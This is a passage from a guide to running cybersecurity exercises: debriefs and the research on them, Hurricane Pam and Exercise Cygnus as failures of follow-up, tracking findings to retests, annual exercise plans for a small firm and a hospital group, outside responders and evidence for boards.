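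Organisers often leave too little time for the debrief. In the 25 exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran, trainees consistently wanted a longer debrief than the schedule allowed, and the researchers warn that trainees can leave without a checklist or a commitment to any next step. If an exercise is running late, dropping the last two injects is better than shortening the debrief.

### What research on debriefing has found

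The evidence for reviews is stronger than the evidence for cyber exercises. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples, many from medicine, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* They counted a discussion as a debrief only if it actively involved the participants, aimed at learning instead of judgement, concerned specific events and drew on more than one source of information.

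Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average (*d* = 0.67), or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the average effect as an improvement of about 25 percent, which matches a difference in rank. An average team with a debrief would do better than about 75 percent of teams without one, 25 percentage points above the midpoint. A team that needed 200 minutes to contain an attack would not necessarily need 150 after a debrief.

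The effect was 1.07 in studies where somebody rated the performance and 0.58 where the measure was objective, which is another reason to prefer timings to questionnaires. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, and only six of the 46 samples involved real work rather than simulations. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes, and longer ones did not clearly work better. The trainees who wanted more time may still be right, because these studies mostly reviewed short tasks, and a three-hour intrusion involves many more decisions to discuss.

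*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect of 0.79. Part of the difference from the earlier figure may be because this one includes several kinds of training outcome, while the earlier one covers performance alone. Reviews worked better when they used objective records, such as a video, and when their focus matched the participants, so that a team discussed its teamwork and an individual discussed their own actions.

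The two analyses seem to disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator were about three times as effective, but only two of their samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led the review themselves. Their analysis is larger, so a response team that knows its work could probably run its own review from the timeline, with an outsider only to keep time and take notes. Executives who have never met the analyst may need more help.

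It is less certain how long the benefit lasts. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2020) trained students to escape from a simulated burning building. They randomly assigned half to review their performance after practice sessions and half to do an unrelated reading task. When 84 of the students returned about 12 weeks later, those who had held reviews had lost slightly more of their skill and regained it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was small and tested individuals playing a computer game, but it suggests that changing the plan, the contract or the access rights is safer than relying on staff to remember a good discussion for a year.

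### Why findings go unfixed: Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge planning for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

*Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), testimony by the head of the company that ran the Pam exercise, shows that its forecasts matched much of what happened in Katrina. The forecast was for 55,000 people in public shelters before the storm, and the real number was about 60,000. The exercise also projected about 234,000 collapsed buildings, and Katrina destroyed 250,000 homes. The death forecast was much too high, at more than 60,000. Louisiana had reported about 1,100 deaths by January 2006, with over 3,000 people still missing. One reason for the gap is that between 80 and 90 percent of residents left before Katrina, compared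 with 36 percent in the scenario. Beriwal credits good weather forecasts for much of this evacuation, and argues that Pam's projected death toll also influenced officials.

Some of the planning helped. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, rescuers used an idea from the workshops and first carried people to the nearest high ground, where others were to pick them up and take them to medical centres. But the second step often failed because there was no transport, and many people waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

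Officials had anticipated that problem at a follow-up workshop in July 2005. They concluded that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm, and reported that transport planning was less than 10 percent complete. No level of government arranged the buses, and the contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived.

A lack of money was one obstacle to the follow-up. FEMA committed more than $1.5 million to the project, but had to postpone a session planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel. The Senate chapter notes that Louisiana could have considered paying. It is not known how many people the missing sessions would have helped. Pam was meant to produce the first draft of a plan rather than test a finished one, so much of the work was incomplete rather than ignored.

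In 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, quotes its report as finding that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The public inquiry into COVID-19 heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government, so councils couldn't act on them.

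Cygnus rehearsed influenza and did not predict COVID-19, so even a plan that corrected every fault it found would have faced a new coronavirus with different properties. But its general warning was right, and it came more than three years before the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) follows its discussion of the value of pandemic exercises with a section headed "A lack of action". The inquiry's recommendations include regular UK-wide exercises and publication of the lessons, and the UK Government (2025) was still issuing progress updates on both in June 2025.

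A company can repeat both failures on a small scale. It may pay for a day of exercise and have no money left for the contract change that the exercise showed it needed. Or it may keep the after-action report confidential, with good reason, because the report lists weaknesses, but then never tell the SOC contractor which weakness the contractor has to fix. The organiser can restrict the full report and still send each finding to the person who has to deal with it.

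### From a finding to a passed retest

Each finding needs one owner, a deadline, a budget and a retest. The owner should be a person with authority over what has to change, because if the owner is just "IT", no individual has to explain a missed deadline. Whoever controls the budget should approve the money at the review or within a few days. It helps to reserve some of the money before the exercise, when nobody knows which team's weaknesses it will be used to fix.

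The organiser writes the pass condition for the retest before the repair begins, because people are otherwise tempted to accept whatever the repair achieves. A finding stays open until the retest passes, even if the owner has bought the software or rewritten the procedure. If the executives decide that a repair costs too much, one of them accepts the risk in writing and sets a date to reconsider, and the finding stays on the list.

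A firm with one IT manager can't fix thirty problems at once, but it can start with the three or four that used the most minutes in the time budget or left the intruder with the most access. *Optimising Feedback*, on the Australian Army's training site The Cove, advises planning a meeting four to six weeks after the final review of a big exercise to check how well the team has carried out its action plan. Four to six weeks is also a sensible first deadline for small repairs.

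The following invented case takes one finding at the pump manufacturer from the first observation to closure.

| Week | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a night drill, the analyst correctly identifies the attack at minute 55. The order to isolate the sales server comes at minute 205, and the technician carries it out at minute 225. | Observed |
| 0 | The review finds the cause. The standing permission covers the firm's own staff, but the night analyst works for the SOC contractor, whose rules require a call first. | Open |
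| 1 | The IT manager becomes the owner, with a deadline in week 6. The finance director approves £4,000 for the contract change and new access rights. | Open |
| 5 | The contractor changes its rule and briefs its analysts. | Open |
| 6 | In the first retest, the analyst tries to isolate a spare server at minute 50, but the console rejects the command. The analyst wakes the IT manager, who isolates it at minute 140. | Failed |
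| 7 | The IT manager finds that the new access rights cover office computers but not servers, and corrects them. | Open |
| 8 | A different analyst, with a different alert, isolates the spare server at minute 72. | First pass |
| 9 | A third analyst does it at minute 81. | Closed |

The organiser wrote the pass condition in week 1. Two analysts, on separate, unannounced nights, each had to isolate the server by minute 90 without calling anyone. The spare server had the same access settings as the real one. Until the repair was ready, the duty executive kept a separate phone switched on at night, which reduced the risk but didn't count towards closure.

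Many firms would have closed the finding after the failed retest in week 6. The contractor had changed its rule, the analyst had followed it, and the 140-minute response would have been fast enough to stop an attacker who needed three hours. But the response was that fast only because the IT manager answered the phone. If he or she had missed the call, the server might have stayed connected until morning.

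Two passes show that the repair can work but not that it is reliable, since by the same formula they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The IT manager therefore closes the finding but adds the isolation to the routine night drills, and reopens the finding if an analyst fails a drill.

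## Planning a year of exercises and judging whether it was enough

The pump manufacturer needed nine weeks and three retests to close one finding, so a yearly plan has to leave time for repairs. A large exercise every month would produce findings faster than staff could fix them.

Short, simple exercises should come first. A call-out drill reveals a wrong phone number in fifteen minutes. In a functional exercise with 25 participants, the same wrong number might hold everyone up for an hour, and the organiser would learn little about the later steps.

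The hours in both plans are estimates. They cover the organisation's own staff time, including preparation and debriefs, but not suppliers' fees or the repairs.

### A year for a 60-person firm

Take an engineering consultancy with one IT manager, an office manager and an outside provider that monitors its alerts.

| Month | Exercise | Staff-hours | IT manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Check the contact list, the list of internet-facing systems and the supplier contracts | 6 | 4 |
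| All year | Twelve call-out drills, one a month | 6 | 1 |
| March | One-hour tabletop for five people on who may shut down what | 14 | 6 |
| April | The provider's night analyst isolates a spare laptop without ringing anyone | 4 | 3 |
| June | Restore one server from backup | 6 | 6 |
| September | Timed tabletop for six people, with the provider on the phone | 26 | 8 |
| October | The provider sorts 40 old alerts without its AI tool and reports the times | 2 | 2 |
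| November | Retests of whatever failed | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **36** |

If the January check shows that nobody can log in to the backup system, the firm should fix that before the June restoration, which would otherwise fail for a known reason. The lawyer and the insurer need to join only the last half-hour of the September tabletop. A firm that can't spare 72 hours should run only the exercises in the first three rows, which take 26 hours.

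### A year for a hospital group with its own SOC

This group has six hospitals and 20 security analysts.

| Quarter | Exercise | How the hours add up | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check of contacts, permissions and system lists | 6 hospitals × 10 | 60 |
| 1 to 4 | Sixty call-out drills | 60 × 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | One-hour tabletop in each hospital | 6 × (8 people × 2, plus 4 to prepare) | 120 |
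| 2 | Triage drill in three rounds, including one without AI | 20 analysts × 5, plus 40 to prepare | 140 |
| 2 | Ward staff work from paper records in a training room | 30 people × 2, plus 20 to prepare | 80 |
| 2 | Joint red-and-blue testing | 5 people × 32 | 160 |
| 3 | Functional exercise by day | 25 participants × 6, 8 controllers × 10, plus 100 to prepare | 330 |
| 3 | Joint exercise with suppliers, authorities and another hospital group | 15 people × 4, plus 60 to prepare | 120 |
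| 4 | Functional exercise at night | As by day | 330 |
| 4 | Covert assumed-breach test by human testers, away from clinical systems | Control team of 3 × 60, plus 120 for the closing workshops | 300 |
| 2 to 4 | Retests | | 200 |
| **Total** | | | **1,870** |

That is slightly more than one full-time post. The daytime exercise comes before the night one so that the group can first fix the faults unrelated to the time of day. If the fixes run late, the group should postpone the night exercise.

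The paper-records session is easy to leave out because it involves no security staff. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, who wants exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services running during a breach. An executive who has seen a ward manage without its computers for two hours can approve a shutdown with more confidence.

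A bank could use much the same plan, with payments in place of wards. In a year when the law requires a threat-led test, that test would replace the covert one and take many more hours.

### When to add an exercise

Organisations should test a new AI tool on old alerts before letting it act. They should do the same when the supplier changes the model in an existing tool, so the contract should require notice of such changes. A new monitoring provider should isolate a spare machine at night within its first two weeks, because its accounts may lack permissions the old provider had.

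Changes in attackers' capabilities are harder to use as a trigger for an extra exercise. AI companies release new models too often to run an exercise for each one. A more practical rule is to compare the fastest attack documented by investigators with the organisation's own slowest containment time on each shift, which takes ten minutes at a desk. If the attack is now faster than containment, the organisation decides which step to shorten and exercises that step. Reports of attacks that are harder to detect would instead justify another round of joint red-and-blue testing.

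A real incident tests much of what an exercise would. After the review, the organisation should retest only what it fixed, once staff have rested. It can cancel a planned exercise if it has already learned from the incident what the exercise was meant to show. A serious incident at a supplier or a similar organisation is worth a half-hour tabletop exercise based on the published facts.

### What outsiders have to do

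An outside party that only sends an observer adds little. Each should perform the task it would have in a real incident.

| Outside party | Task in the exercise | Fault it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring provider | Isolate a spare machine at night | Its own rules require a call first |
| AI supplier | Replace a blocked key on a test account | The only route to support is a web form |
| Cloud supplier | Restore an administrator's access when the company login is off | The proof of identity is in the email system that is down |
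| Insurer | Take the first call and name the responders it will pay for | The firm's chosen responder is not among them |
| Lawyers | Approve a notice and a first public statement | Nobody has given them a night-time number |
| Sector body | Pass a warning to other members | Nobody knows which details the victim may share |
| Authorities | Confirm the contact and the reporting route | The contact has moved to another job |

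A large cloud company won't join a 60-person firm's tabletop. The firm can still send an ordinary support request and time the reply, or ask to join an exercise that its monitoring provider runs for several customers.

The FBI is currently trying to meet companies before they become victims. Many victims contact the bureau only after the attack is over. Its Countershift campaign, which runs from 30 November to 1 March, involves staff from all 55 field offices and is open to firms of every size (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). The campaign's topics include tampered software updates, impersonation, and outages that disable recovery systems (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). An outage of this kind would be a good complication to add to the June restoration.

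Participants should also know that the company will need someone other than the FBI to rebuild its servers. Under the FBI's cyber strategy, the bureau's role in a significant incident is to investigate, collect evidence, find others the same attackers have targeted and look for ways to disrupt the attackers.

### The CISA collaboration playbook

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook grew out of the two tabletop exercises of 2024. It is voluntary and meant for companies that build, supply or use AI systems.

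CISA asks organisations to report incidents and weaknesses that involve an AI system. Useful details include how they noticed the problem, which model or product it affected, what the attacker did, what traces remain and how they have responded. CISA also explains how it may share the information. Companies that report this way are legally protected largely by a 2015 law that lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so a lawyer should check its current status before an incident.

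The playbook's questions make sense for a prompt injection, where the company's AI assistant is part of the incident. If ARTEX breaks in through an old dealer portal, the victim may have no AI system to describe, and an ordinary incident report would suit the case better.

It is unclear how much anyone still uses the playbook. CISA still describes it as a future document on its web page about the exercises, though the page offers the exercise scenarios for reuse. Geller (2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, and Geller (2026) reports that it has no place in the White House's AI task force in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

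*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published newer guidance in October 2026, with ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent goes rogue. A planner can still use the playbook's questions as a form for the data collector to fill in during an exercise. Before relying on the playbook to get help, the planner should call CISA and ask who would respond to a request.

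### When every victim calls the same responders

On 29 October 2026, the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 companies, which found that the surge was uneven. GuidePoint reported five times as many calls for response teams from its regular customers. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in incidents over the year, and Rapid7 handled 41 percent more, but no more severe ones. By mid-November, some of the best-known responders were also struggling, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

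A retainer, a contract that reserves a responder's help in advance, solves less of this than its buyer may expect. Google Cloud's *Tackle breaches confidently* advertises a Mandiant retainer with a two-hour response time. In the daytime time budget, the analyst finishes checking the alert at minute 55. If the firm called them then, responders who took the full two hours would join at minute 175, five minutes before the attacker gained privileged access. Even if responders meet the two-hour commitment, the firm has to make the first containment decisions alone.

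The promise is also hardest to keep when a shared supplier is the cause. Suppose a responder has 12 teams and 200 customers with retainers, and a compromised backup service affects 20 of those customers on the same day. All 20 call, and eight have to wait for a team to finish with another customer.

Before signing a contract, a customer should ask the responder how many other customers hold the same guarantee and in what order it would serve them. The contract should state when a specialist starts work, because a "response" may be only a return call. It should also let the responder work remotely on systems it can already access. A refund for lateness is worth having, but it won't restore the customer's systems. A second responder is useful if it doesn't depend on the same subcontractors and the insurer agrees in advance to pay for it.

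Two customers of the same incident responder can hold their exercises on the same morning to test how it decides whom to help first. The responder's duty manager should know only that a drill may come that month. A small firm can get most of the benefit from an exercise of its own in which its responders are unavailable until the next morning, as in the scenario with several attacks at once. It then practises what it can do alone, such as isolating machines, saving logs and disconnecting the backups.

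Paying a ransom may not be quick either. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that an American company tried to pay, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. If managers regard payment as their fallback, a good inject for their exercise is an extortionist who stops answering.

Some of the specialists Zurier quotes want the US government to fund regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. This would help a water utility with nobody on duty at night, but if one wave of attacks hit the whole region, the operators would again be waiting for the same help. The hospital group and a group elsewhere could also agree to lend each other analysts. They would have to practise this, because a borrowed analyst without a login or a confidentiality agreement can't do much on the first day.

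### Evidence for a board, an auditor or a regulator

*Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, recommends asking whether an organisation has tested how quickly it can make and document major decisions, such as taking a revenue-generating system offline. This is a better question than whether it has a cyber programme, since almost any organisation can answer yes to that.

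| Evidence to ask for | What real preparation looks like | Sign of a staged exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The timed log of a drill outside working hours | Times that match the tickets and call records, including the slowest | Every time is a round number, or the tickets date from the next day |
| The failures found | At least one that cost money or embarrassed someone senior | Every finding recommends "more awareness" |
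| The retests | Pass conditions that predate the repairs, and some failed attempts | The owner closed every finding at the review |
| A drill without the AI tool | Speed and missed attacks for the same analysts with and without it | Staff only described what they would do |
| The attendance list | Deputies, night staff and the monitoring provider | The same six managers every year |
| One decision to shut something down | Who decided, when, and on what evidence | The minutes record a discussion but no decision |

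A board should be concerned if its exercises never find a serious fault. If a reasonably demanding exercise has a 70% chance of finding at least one, and the exercises are independent, the chance that six in a row find none is less than one in a thousand (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). Such a record probably means that the scenarios were too easy or that somebody removed the failures from the report.

None of these signs proves much alone. An announced date is normal for training, and a small firm may have only six managers. An auditor can learn more by choosing one closed finding and asking to see the repair work, or by calling the night analyst and asking which systems they may isolate without permission. Both checks take a few minutes and are hard to prepare for.

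Boards can discourage staging by holding managers responsible for overdue repairs and leaving the number of findings out of their appraisals.

### Whether to patch first

Most official advice gives exercises a modest place. Exercising the response plan is one of the FBI's ten recommended actions, according to MeriTalk, alongside measures such as stronger logins, offline backups and fewer administrator rights. Alston & Bird's *FBI Launches Operation Winter SHIELD in Effort to Advance Cyber Resilience* quotes Brett Leatherman, the head of the bureau's cyber division, as saying that the controls are not meant "to check boxes". CISA starts with exposed systems, patching, logins, access rights and network separation, then adds practised response plans, according to Zorz (2026) in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*.

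Recent attacks support that order. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to compromise devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Stronger login security would probably have stopped that attack, and the victims did not need an exercise to find the weakness.

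Small firms can no longer rely on attackers finding them uninteresting. Zorz summarises an argument by Florian Roth of Nextron Systems that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas cheap AI agents can examine anyone's forgotten subdomains and old code. Roth wants organisations to limit what attackers can reach to what staff need. Roth also points out that deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour after an instant alert, and patching won't shorten that delay.

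Of the hours the consultancy spends on exercises, only the IT manager's 36 could go to security work instead, because the directors can't patch servers. Setting up phishing-resistant logins for all 60 employees would take 20 hours if each took 20 minutes. A firm without such logins should set them up before spending that time on exercises.

The better choice can change as the firm improves its defences, as this invented example shows. Suppose the firm has a 10 percent chance each year of an intrusion that costs £500,000, so its expected annual loss is £50,000. If better logins halved that chance, they would save £25,000. Exercises that reduced the damage by a fifth would save £10,000, so the logins come first. Once they are in place, the expected loss is £25,000 and the exercises would save £5,000. If another 36 hours of patching removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, it would save £2,500,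 and the exercises would be the better choice. The assumed reduction of a fifth is the least certain figure, because little research links exercises to smaller losses.

An organisation should postpone its larger exercises if it knows that administrators log in with only a password, that an internet-facing system has an unpatched flaw that attackers are exploiting, or that it has no working backup. It should still hold the call-out drills and the one-hour tabletop, which take little of the technicians' time, because an intruder may arrive before the fixes are finished.

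Some basic security weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. A hospital may have to keep a scanner with outdated software for another two years because the manufacturer offers no update. It should separate the scanner from the rest of the network as far as it can, then rehearse disconnecting it and sending patients elsewhere.
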